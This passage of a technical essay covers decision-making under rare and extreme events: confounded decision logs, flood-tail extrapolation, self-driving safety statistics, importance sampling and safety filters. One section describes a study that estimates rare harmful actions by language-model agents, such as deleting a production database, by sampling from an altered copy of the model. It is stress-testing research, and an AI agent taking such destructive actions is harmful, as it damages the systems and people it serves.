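*Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2024) adapts conformal prediction to a new policy for one-step decisions. The method gives a range for the outcome of an individual case, which is more useful than an average if the decision is risky. But it assumes that the recorded context contains everything that influenced both the past action and the outcome, and the dam's log does not meet this assumption. The thesis treats statistical uncertainty and causal unidentifiability as separate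 problems and uses worst-case causal bounds for the second.

### Can anyone decide with such wide bounds?

A range from 5.5% to 79.5% looks useless to an engineer who has to set a gate, and Cornish and colleagues acknowledge that Manski's bounds have a reputation for being uninformative. The width matters because a designer who compared only the worst cases would wrongly prefer a gate that is always closed (28.6%) to one that is always open (79.5%). The operators' practice has a known danger rate of 8.1%, which is lower than either worst case, but a controller without a telephone cannot reproduce it.

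Reporting only the log's figure of 21.1% would mislead in the same direction, but a defensible assumption can narrow the limits. Opening the gate lets water out, so any day that would be dangerous with the gate open would also be dangerous with it closed. Among the days when the operators kept the gate closed, only those that turned out dangerous, 2.64% of all days, could then have been dangerous with it open. This lowers the upper limit for $do(\text{open})$ from 79.5% to $5.48 + 2.64 = 8.12\%$. The same assumption raises the lower limit for $do(\text{closed})$ to 8.12%.

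One physical fact has therefore reduced the first range from 74 points to less than 3, and settled which action is safer. If the owner can accept danger on up to 10% of days, the designers know that an always-open gate meets that limit. The reduction in danger could still be anything from 0 to 23 points.

Designers usually want to know whether a new policy improves on the existing one, and rarely want to compare "always open" with "always closed". *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (2024) calculates ranges for such comparisons, under Manski's assumptions or Rosenbaum's. If a new policy would have made the same choice as the operators on 95% of the logged days, the log shows its outcome on those days. For decisions taken one day at a time, the new danger rate can therefore differ from 8.1% by at most 5 percentage points. If the new policy departs from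 the operators only by opening a gate that they kept closed, the danger rate cannot rise.

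## Estimating the probability of rare extreme events

The reservoir's two-entry log contains 812 dangerous days, enough for the designers to estimate how often danger occurs when the operators run the reservoir. They cannot estimate the frequency of the most damaging floods this way, because the log contains few or none. To decide how to prepare for a flood larger than any on record, they need some idea of how probable it is.

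### Rare, extreme and novel events

An event is rare if its probability is low, and extreme if it is unusually large or damaging. A gate jam that happens once in twenty years is rare but may do no harm. More extreme floods are rarer, so a statistician can estimate how often large floods will occur from the smaller ones on record.

A novel event is a type of event that appears in neither the record nor the model, such as the failure of an upstream dam. Extrapolating from floods caused by rain and snow cannot give its probability.

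### What thirty clean years show

Engineers call a flood a 1-in-200-year flood if the chance of one at least that large is 1/200 in any year. A 30-year log misses such a flood with probability

$$(1 - 1/200)^{30} = 0.86.$$

The designers would therefore probably never have seen one, even though the chance of at least one in the next hundred years is 39%.

Suppose the reservoir has not overflowed in thirty years. If the yearly risk of an overflow is $p$, the chance of thirty years without one is $(1-p)^{30}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is 9.5%. The designers can say with 95% confidence that the risk is below about 9.5% a year, or roughly one overflow a decade. Campi's theorem gave a lower figure, about 3%, for the chance that next year's flood exceeds the largest of the last thirty. This is an average over possible records, and the corresponding limit at 95% confidence is again 9.5%.

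To show at the same confidence that the risk is below $p$, the designers need

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

years without an overflow. For a risk of 1 in 1,000, this is 2,995 years.

These figures assume that the years are independent and that the yearly risk stays the same. A changing climate would break the second assumption, and the change may not show up in thirty years of data. If the yearly chance of the 1-in-200-year flood had doubled before the log began, there would still be a 74% chance that the log contained no such flood.

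The limit on overflows also applies only to the operators' policy, so the designers do better to estimate how often floods of each size arrive, which does not depend on the gate, and separately work out how the new controller would handle each one.

### Extrapolating from smaller floods

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that estimates the probability of events larger than those on record. Its central theorem concerns the maximum of many independent values from one distribution. If this maximum, suitably rescaled, settles into any limiting distribution as the number of values grows, the limit must have the form

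$$P(\text{maximum} \le z) = \exp\Big\{-\Big[1+\xi\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\Big]^{-1/\xi}\Big\}.$$

Averages similarly tend towards a Gaussian distribution, whatever the distribution of the original values. Hydrologists fit three parameters to the largest flow of each year. The location $\mu$ and scale $\sigma$ describe ordinary yearly floods, and the tail parameter $\xi$ controls how quickly larger floods become less probable. If $\xi$ is negative, floods have an upper limit. If it is zero, the probability falls roughly exponentially with size, and if it is positive, more slowly, as a power of the size.

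Suppose the log establishes the two flood levels for which it has the best evidence. Half of all years have a maximum flow above 500 cubic metres per second, and one year in ten has a maximum above 800. The curves below, which show flows in the same units, all agree with both facts.

| Tail parameter $\xi$ | 30-year flood | 200-year flood | 1,000-year flood | A flood above 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
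| −0.2 | 930 | 1,100 | 1,200 | Never |
| 0 | 980 | 1,280 | 1,540 | Once in 770 years |
| 0.2 | 1,040 | 1,600 | 2,270 | Once in 150 years |

The 30-year floods differ by about 12%, but the 1,000-year floods differ by almost a factor of two. If the dam can safely pass 1,500 cubic metres per second, a larger flood is either impossible or fairly likely within the dam's lifetime, depending on the tail parameter.

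Thirty yearly maxima are too few to estimate $\xi$ precisely. When $\xi$ is near zero, the usual large-sample formula gives a standard error of about $0.69/\sqrt{n}$. For $n=30$ that is 0.13, so a 95% range extends about 0.25 to either side of the estimate and could include the values of $\xi$ in all three rows. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 190 years of data.

Designers can use more of the log by including every flood above a high threshold, instead of only the largest flood each year. A related theorem then gives the form of the tail, with the same $\xi$. Designers can also pool the records of neighbouring rivers if they assume that the rivers share a tail parameter.

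All these methods fit a curve to moderate floods and assume that larger floods follow the same curve. This assumption is doubtful if the largest floods have a different cause. On a river where snowmelt causes nearly every yearly maximum, the flood from a tropical storm that reaches the valley once a century may not follow the curve.

### How far must a self-driving car drive?

Evidence can accumulate much faster from a large fleet of cars than from one dam. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the formula for clean years to miles driven. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. An autonomous fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

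That is the best case, because it allows no deaths. Measuring the death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, since the relative error of a count $x$ is about $1.96/\sqrt{x}$ at 95% confidence. At the human rate, this takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before releasing the cars. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Ladkin (2025) complains that a paper on this argument did not mention its predecessors in aerospace, published almost 25 years earlier by Butler and Finelli and by Littlewood and Strigini.

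Less severe outcomes need far fewer miles because they are more common. *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019) reproduces the full set of results:

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without an event to match it | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to show a rate 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

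The last row allows for events during the test and gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Its successor, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. In September 2026 Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Most of these miles came from its taxi service, so most of the evidence came after the company had begun selling rides to the public.

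Waymo's original analysis compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets in the same five metropolitan areas, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The approximate counts below follow from the published percentages and differences.

| Outcome | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
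| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The mileage is large enough for a conclusive comparison of injury crashes and airbag deployments. If we treat the human rates as exact and allow only for chance, the reduction in injury crashes is between about 79% and 85%. For serious injuries, three events are compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 over the same mileage, so the reduction is between about 85% and 99%. The cars' serious-injury rate is clearly below the human rate, but it remains uncertain by a factor of 14.

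The company says it has too few miles to detect a significant difference in deaths alone, and it gives no separate figure for them. At the national rate for 2013, which Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over this distance. So even if the cars were no safer than human drivers, they would have a 5% chance of recording no deaths.

Common outcomes could be measured much earlier than rare ones. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that 7.1 million miles were enough for one study to find an 80% lower rate of injury crashes. A later study had 56.7 million miles and could compare eleven types of crash.

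*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Researchers read the crash reports and kept only those that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction was 35% in San Francisco and 76% in Phoenix. In Austin, where the sample was small, the cars had 4% more crashes.

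Neither comparison covers freeways, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The cars also often travel empty, so fewer people can be hurt. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is about the same as the reduction in injury crashes. Empty cars are therefore unlikely to explain most of the benefit.

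### Records that mix software versions

Waymo's 271 million miles come from many releases of its software. The company pools the miles because smaller groups would give less precise results and because it wants to measure the service's effect so far. A pooled rate measures that effect well, but it does not give the risk of the release now on the road. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that testing supports a reliability claim only if it used the same version of the software.

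Human drivers in Waymo's areas have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. If the count started again with every release, each one would need about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it is no worse than human drivers. A fleet that drives millions of miles a week can do this in weeks. For deaths, each release would need about 275 million miles, and the company would probably replace the software before the fleet had driven that far.

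Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, look for a middle way between counting old evidence in full and discarding it. In their example, a car moves from winter to summer driving with the same software. An assessor starts out 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 driving scenarios, and 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Many prior distributions fit these beliefs, so the method calculates the lowest resulting confidence, across all of them, that the summer failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

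After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, that confidence is 84.4%. Another 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raise it to 89.9%, and further winter driving adds little. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate that 1,000 winter scenarios are worth about 120 summer ones. They leave software updates to future work. An assessor would need good reasons for 90% confidence that an update made nothing worse, since a small change to a learned controller can alter its behaviour in untested situations.

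Old records may also lack necessary detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can override a car's planned manoeuvre. The monitor fails if it brakes unnecessarily or lets a dangerous manoeuvre go ahead. They show that if a log records the number of failures but not their type, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be cautious. When the monitor brakes, nobody observes what would have happened otherwise, so someone has to reconstruct it with a model. Successive decisions are also related, so treating them as independent is at best an approximation.

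### Making failures common in a simulation

Designers can run a simulated plant far more often than a real one, but plain simulation is also slow for rare events. Each run draws random disturbances from their assumed distribution and records whether the system failed. If the true probability of failure is $P$, the relative error after $N$ runs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-P}{NP}}.$$

Estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million failure with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 million runs. At one second per run, that is more than three years of computing.

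Importance sampling draws the disturbances from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which failures are common. It then corrects for the change by giving each failure a weight. Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, write the estimate as

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\text{run } i \text{ fails}\}\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

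where $p$ is the assumed density of the disturbances, $q$ is the proposal, and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is right on average as long as $q$ can produce every kind of failure that $p$ can.

Suppose that a system has one Gaussian disturbance and fails when it exceeds 4.75 standard deviations, which happens once in a million runs. Moving the mean of the sampling distribution from 0 to 4.75 standard deviations, without changing its width, makes half of all runs fail. A failure exactly at the threshold has a weight of 0.0000124, and failures beyond it have smaller weights. The average weight over all runs, counting runs without a failure as zero, is one in a million. A relative error of 10% now takes about 540 runs instead of 100 million, which at one second per run reduces the computing time from three years to nine minutes.

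A poor proposal can give a wrong answer that looks precise. Suppose the system also fails when the disturbance falls below −4.75, so the true probability of failure is two in a million. The shifted distribution almost never produces such a low value. After 540 runs, the estimate would still be about one in a million, with an apparent error of 10%, and the results would give no sign that half of the failures were missing.

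Realistic simulations have many disturbances, which makes it harder to choose a proposal. The cross-entropy method finds one in stages. It runs the simulation, keeps the runs that came closest to failure, fits a new sampling distribution to them, and repeats until failures are common. Kruse and colleagues tested this and a related method on a simulated F-16 fighter diving towards the ground. A controller levels the wings and pulls up while its roll and pitch sensors drift, so a run involves 202 random numbers. Fitting a Gaussian in that many dimensions means estimating more than 20,000 variances and covariances. Kruse and colleagues also tested versions that restricted the proposals to a few directions of variation, and these gave the smallest errors on all five test problems.

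### Simulating aircraft that almost collide

Airliners show why engineers need such methods. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) puts the present rate of mid-air collisions at about one per 650 million flight hours of jet transport. The world's jets fly about 75 million hours a year. They would all have to use a new system for about 26 years without a collision to show from the record alone, at 95% confidence, that it was no worse than the present one.

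Engineers estimate the risk of a mid-air collision by simulating close encounters between two aircraft. For ACAS X, the newest collision avoidance system, they extracted encounters from nine months of radar tracks covering most of the continental United States and fitted a two-part probabilistic model to them. The first part generates the aircraft's starting positions and speeds, and the second generates how they move from one moment to the next. The engineers then simulated each generated encounter with and without the system.

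Because collisions are rare, engineers count near-collisions, in which aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Fewer than one in ten of these would be a collision. By this kind of analysis, the older system, TCAS, cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and the pilots follow its advice. Near-collisions can have a probability as low as one in a billion per encounter, so plain simulation would take billions of runs. Importance sampling simulates dangerous encounters more often than they would occur and weights the results to correct for this.

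Adaptive stress testing searches for failures instead of estimating their probability. One of its first uses was testing aircraft collision avoidance systems. In that application, a reinforcement learning algorithm chooses the disturbances, such as sensor errors and the movements of the other aircraft. Its reward rises as the aircraft get closer together and falls when it chooses improbable disturbances, so it tends to find the most likely ways for the system to fail. Researchers have since applied the method to self-driving cars and language models.

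The method gives engineers specific failures to study and repair, and these can help them choose a proposal for importance sampling. A search that finds no failure is harder to interpret, because the algorithm may have missed one. Such a search gives no upper limit on the probability of failure, whereas 3 million plain Monte Carlo runs without a failure would support a limit of one in a million at 95% confidence.

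### Certified estimates

An importance sampling estimate is right on average, but designers usually want a limit that holds with a stated confidence after a finite number of runs. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) derived one in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*. A single failure with an enormous weight could change the estimate completely, so they draw a share $\alpha$ of the runs from a distribution aimed at failures and the rest from the ordinary one. This keeps every weight at or below $W = 1/(1-\alpha)$.

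With probability at least $1-\beta$, the true failure probability is at most

$$\bar Z + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\,W,$$

where $\bar Z$ is the estimate and $\hat V$ is the variance of the weighted results. If the proposal is good, the variance is small and the last term dominates, so the excess over the true value shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. With plain simulation it shrinks only as $1/\sqrt N$.

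Dietrich and colleagues tested the bound on a car that has to brake behind another. Engineers had calculated a set of safe starting positions and speeds by assuming the car could brake at 8 metres per second squared, but the simulated car could brake at only 3. The program learned where in the set the collisions occurred and concentrated its simulations there. The limits approached the true failure probability at close to the predicted rate of $1/N$.

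The guarantee requires many runs when events are very rare. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and 95% confidence, the last term alone is about $17/N$, so certifying a probability below one in a million takes at least 17 million runs, even if the other two terms are zero. This is more than the 3 million failure-free plain runs that would support the same limit, and far more than the 540 runs that gave a good estimate in the Gaussian example. That example relied on knowing exactly where the failures were, which the certified bound does not assume.

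### Rare failures of autonomous agents

Software agents built on language models now run code, manage files and make payments. They choose their words partly at random, so the same instruction can lead to different actions. If a billion people ran agents, a one-in-a-billion failure would occur regularly. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often this random choice of words leads to a specified event, such as deleting a production database.

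The number of possible outputs makes it hard to choose a proposal by hand. Even the small model GPT-2 can produce about $10^{47}$ different sequences of ten tokens, the word fragments that such models use. Yang and colleagues use an altered copy of the model itself as the proposal. They proceed as follows:

1. Choose a signal that tends to rise as the event gets closer, such as the probability of a delete command. It need not match the event exactly.
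2. Adjust the copy's weights to raise this signal, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.
3. Generate outputs from the copy and check which of them contain the event.
4. Weight each of those outputs by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

Without the penalty in step 2, the copy could learn one unnatural way to produce the event and neglect the ways the original model would usually produce it. The estimate would then miss most of the probability, as in the example with two kinds of failure.

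They tested the method on more than 300 events with known probabilities, using two models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. In the easiest setting to check, where the event is the appearance of particular tokens, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for probabilities between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$, counting the training of the copy. With 128 GPT-2 outputs per estimate, 95% of estimates for events rarer than $10^{-7}$ were within about a factor of 16 of the true value. That is accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not to compare two similar versions of an agent.

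These tests used small models and simple events, because checking the method requires an independent estimate of the true probability. Each estimate also applies to one fixed instruction. The risk in practice depends on how often people give each instruction, which Yang and colleagues do not estimate.

### What the simulation assumes

Every probability these methods estimate depends on the simulator and its model of the disturbances. Running more simulations reduces the sampling error but does not correct a wrong model.

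In the Gaussian example, 540 runs gave the probability of failure to within 10%. If the real disturbances have a standard deviation 10% larger than assumed, the true probability is almost 8 times the estimate. If they have the assumed standard deviation but follow a Student distribution with five degrees of freedom, a common choice for data with occasional large values, the true probability is more than 800 times the estimate. That distribution has a tail parameter of 0.2, as in the last row of the flood table, compared with zero for a Gaussian. With a few dozen observations, a statistician often couldn't tell the two distributions apart.

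Collision avoidance has the same weakness. TCAS assumes that pilots start to follow its instructions within five seconds. In 2002, the pilots of one aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, instead followed an air traffic controller's opposite instruction and collided with another aircraft. For new types of aircraft, engineers may have too few radar tracks to fit an encounter model and then have to rely on expert judgement. During the development of ACAS X, engineers flew 279 scripted encounters with real aircraft, partly to check the simulation.

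A language model is unusual because it computes the exact probabilities from which it draws its words, so simulating its choice of words introduces no modelling error. Error can still enter through the replies of other programs and people, which the designers have to simulate or hold fixed.

At the reservoir, the designers could test a simulated controller on floods drawn from each of the three fitted curves. The results would show how the risk depends on the tail parameter and which floods the controller handles badly, but not which curve is right. If the simulator's only disturbances are rain and snowmelt, the dam upstream will not fail in any of 100 million runs, and importance sampling cannot give a weight to a failure that the simulator never produces.

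## Designing controllers for extremes they have not seen

The reservoir's designers cannot tell which of the three flood curves is right, but they still have to choose a gate policy. If they choose the policy with the lowest average cost, the largest floods may hardly affect their choice.

### Two policies with the same average cost

Suppose that one policy keeps the reservoir nearly full. It costs $1 million in an ordinary year and $201 million in a year with a 1-in-200-year flood, because the dam then overflows into a town. A second policy always keeps enough empty space for that flood. It leaves less water to sell, so it costs $2 million every year, with or without a flood. The average yearly cost of the first policy, in millions, is

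$$0.995\times 1 + 0.005\times 201 = 2,$$

the same as that of the second. A learner that minimises average cost has no reason to prefer either, and would choose the full reservoir if it saved another $1,000 a year.

A learner that estimates the averages from a log does worse, because a 30-year log has an 86% chance of containing no such flood. In that case, keeping the reservoir full appears to cost half as much as the other policy.

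### Planning for a set of disturbances

Robust control does without probabilities. The designers choose a set $\mathcal W$ of disturbances that the controller must withstand, and look for the policy whose worst cost over that set is lowest:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_{w\in\mathcal W}\ J(\pi,w)$$

Here $J(\pi,w)$ is the cost of policy $\pi$ under disturbance $w$. If $\mathcal W$ includes the 200-year flood, the worst-case cost is $201 million for filling the reservoir and $2 million for keeping the empty space, so the designers keep the empty space. Without that flood in $\mathcal W$, the worst-case cost of filling the reservoir falls to $1 million, below the $2 million for keeping the empty space, so they fill it. The guarantee holds only if the real disturbance belongs to $\mathcal W$ and the model of the plant is still accurate under it.

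A larger set gives more protection but worse everyday performance. Suppose that keeping room for a flood of 1,000 cubic metres per second means giving up 5% of the water the dam could sell, and each further 500 means giving up another 5%. The chances below come from two of the earlier flood curves.

| Largest flood in the set | Water given up | Yearly chance of a larger flood, $\xi=0$ | Yearly chance of a larger flood, $\xi=0.2$ |
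|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 1 in 34 | 1 in 25 |
| 1,500 | 10% | 1 in 770 | 1 in 150 |
| 2,000 | 15% | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 550 |

The last 5% of the water is probably wasted if $\xi$ is 0 and put to good use if it is 0.2. A set can also be too large to be useful. If it includes the collapse of the dam upstream, and no gate position could save the town from that, every policy has the same worst-case cost, so the formula ranks them equally.

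Measurements can shrink the part of the set that comes from not knowing the plant. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Learning-enhanced robust controller synthesis with rigorous statistical and control-theoretic guarantees*, turn a statistical error bound into a guarantee for the controller:

1. Divide the plant into a known linear part and an unknown curve $\phi$, and take noisy measurements of the curve.
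2. Fit the curve by Gaussian process regression, which gives an estimate $\mu(x)$ and a width $\sigma(x)$ that grows where measurements are sparse. A theorem supplies a multiplier $\beta$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, $|\phi(x)-\mu(x)|\le\beta\,\sigma(x)$ for every $x$ at once.
3. Find two straight lines through the origin that enclose this whole band.
4. Design a controller that stabilises the plant, and meets a stated performance level, for every curve between the two lines.

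Since the true curve lies between the lines with probability at least $1-\delta$, the controller's guarantee holds with at least that probability. In a simulated distillation column, the engineers first assumed slopes between −0.9 and 0.9 and could guarantee a performance level no better than 10.56 (lower is better). Fifty measurements narrowed the slopes to between −0.246 and 0.548, which improved the guaranteed level to 3.16, with probability at least 99.9%.

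The theorem in step 2 requires a limit on how irregular the curve can be. Fiedler and colleagues set it at twice the true value, which they knew because they had made the curve. An engineer with a real plant would have to choose the limit by judgment. The example also covers only inputs between −1 and 1, the range of the measurements, so someone has to show separately that no disturbance pushes the plant outside that range.

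### Weighting the worst years

Designers who do have probabilities can give the tail more weight. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost in the worst share $\alpha$ of cases. For a random cost $C$, Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 2000 that it equals

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_c\Big\{c+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[\max(C-c,\,0)\big]\Big\},$$

where the best $c$ is the cost that separates the worst cases from the rest. For the two gate policies, in millions of dollars:

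| Share of years, $\alpha$ | Full reservoir | Empty space kept |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the plain average) | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 11 | 2 |
| 1% | 101 | 2 |
| 0.5% or less | 201 | 2 |

In the 1% row, half of the worst years contain the flood and half do not, which gives an average of 101. As $\alpha$ shrinks, the objective moves from the average to the worst case.

CVaR is also the highest average cost that can result from multiplying the probabilities of events by up to $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1\%$, the flood's probability could rise from 0.5% to 50%. The objective therefore protects against large underestimates of a probability, but a probability of zero stays zero, so a dam failure that the simulator never produces has no effect on CVaR.

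The designers cannot reliably calculate the 1% CVaR from the log, because 1% of thirty years is less than one year. In a log without the flood, keeping the reservoir full has a CVaR of $1 million and looks like the better policy at every $\alpha$. The designers need to simulate floods, which requires assuming a tail parameter. Unless they use importance sampling, only one simulated year in a hundred counts towards the 1% tail.

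### A fallback that takes over

A third approach leaves the learned policy in charge most of the time and adds a safety filter, which replaces its action with that of a simpler controller when safety is at stake. Engineers first find a set $S$ of states from which the simple controller can keep the plant safe under every disturbance in $\mathcal W$. At each step, the filter then does the following:

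1. It takes the action $u$ that the learned policy proposes.
2. It checks whether $f(x,u,w)$ lies in $S$ for every $w$ in $\mathcal W$.
3. If so, the action goes ahead. If not, the fallback controller acts instead.

A plant that starts in $S$ then stays there, however badly the learned policy behaves. Engineers only have to check the fallback and the set, which is much easier than checking a large neural network. But this guarantee requires that the state is known accurately, the model is valid and disturbances stay within $\mathcal W$. Engineers must also detect equipment faults early enough for the fallback to work.

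For a car approaching an obstacle, the fallback is to brake. Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second, the filter checks every half-second, and the brakes can slow the car by 8 metres per second squared. The car covers 10 metres between checks and needs 25 to stop, so the filter lets it continue while the obstacle is more than 35 metres away. If the road is slippery and the brakes can slow the car by only 3 metres per second squared, stopping takes 67 metres and the car hits the obstacle. A filter designed for that road would intervene at 77 metres, which is also safe on the dry road but slows traffic there. This filter would still intervene too late on ice if the brakes slowed the car even less.

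Fulton and Platzer, in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, begin with several candidate models, each with a computer-checked proof that certain actions are safe if that model is accurate. The controller may take only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate. The program deletes any candidate that an observation contradicts, so the controller has more actions to choose from as it learns. Designers can also add candidates by changing a model's equations, for example by inserting a noise term, as long as the same procedure adjusts the control rule and the proof to match.

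They proved that the controller never enters an unsafe state if one of the candidates is accurate. In a simulation of a car following another, an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration. Over 1,000 training episodes, their method had no crashes, while an earlier method that relied on a single model had 204. The assumption that one of the candidates is accurate is still inductive, and the method also needs at least one action that is safe under all of them. If every safe action has the same result under two candidates, the controller has to remain cautious about both.

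### Construction zones on the freeway

Driverless cars are a hard case for all three approaches, because nobody can list everything that road crews, police officers and other drivers might do. Over their whole mileage, Waymo's taxis have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but they have repeatedly driven into closed freeway lanes.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, describes 13 times its cars entered freeway construction zones. In Phoenix, one car drove past ramp closure signs on April 11 and five did so on April 19. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. In June it updated the software to recognise the zones better,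 rank them above other freeway hazards and slow down near them. Driverless freeway trips resumed on June 25.

Closed-lane incidents involving Waymo cars resumed in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. On November 5, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A spokesman told KQED that the new incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026).

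Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too, and says that the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries. By late November it had recalled all 4,488 of its cars and was still working on a fix. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

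A safety filter would not have helped a car that failed to recognise the closure, because the filter would have used the same mistaken picture of the road. Where the software recognised a closure but ranked another hazard above it, the problem was different, because two safety conditions conflicted and the car prioritised the wrong one. The entries were clustered, with five cars on one day and seven on another. Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place, so these events are weaker evidence about the error rate than the same number of independent events.

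A controller can also recognize a hazard and still respond badly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that detected flood water on a 40-mile-per-hour road in April 2026, slowed down and drove in. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars off fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. Its freeway pause is a similar remedy. When designers cannot make a controller safe for every disturbance, they can sometimes keep it away from the places where the worst ones occur, though this limits the service. A reservoir's owner cannot do this, because a dam cannot be moved out of the way of a flood.

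### When every car stops at once

Stopping is the obvious fallback when a driverless car cannot determine whether it is safe to go. This fallback was tested on a large scale on December 20, 2025, when a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses and traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before going. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion.

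Videos described by Fortune (2025) show cars stopped in the middle of an intersection, so that others had to swerve around them. Waymo (2026) told the state's utilities commission that 829 of its cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes between noon and 11 p.m. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, so fewer than 64 required a person to retrieve the car. As far as Waymo knows, emergency workers moved two cars themselves. Waymo notes that the count includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, so it overstates the number of cars that were waiting for an answer.

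These accounts are consistent. The requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Stopping worked as intended for most cars, but it failed as a fallback for the fleet because the cars shared the same streets and a limited number of remote workers. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some stopped taxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the system treats each car as independent.

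Assuming that cars stop independently can greatly understate the chance that many stop at once. If each of the 829 cars had a 1% chance of being stopped at a given moment, independently of the rest, about eight would be stopped on average, and the chance of 30 or more would be below one in 100 million. But a power cut gives hundreds of cars a reason to stop at the same time. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that in an earthquake or a fire, hundreds of frozen cars could block emergency vehicles.

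Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests, and can now mark an area as blacked out so that its cars send fewer requests. Both changes should make mass stops rarer or shorter, but a stopped car would still obstruct traffic just as much. A safer fallback would be to leave the traffic lane and park, if there is enough room for every car that needs it. Dams can have the same problem. If ten dams on one river are all set to open their gates fully when their reservoirs fill, one wet spell can open all ten, and the town furthest downstream receives the combined release.

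### Fixed rules have design limits too

Hand-written rules can also fail in extremes, so these failures don't show that such rules would be safer. The confirmation procedure that failed in San Francisco was a fixed rule. Waymo had introduced it as a precaution during its early deployment, and it had worked in smaller power cuts. The sugar mill's old controller relied on a false assumption about its flap, and the collision avoidance system TCAS depends on pilots following its advice.

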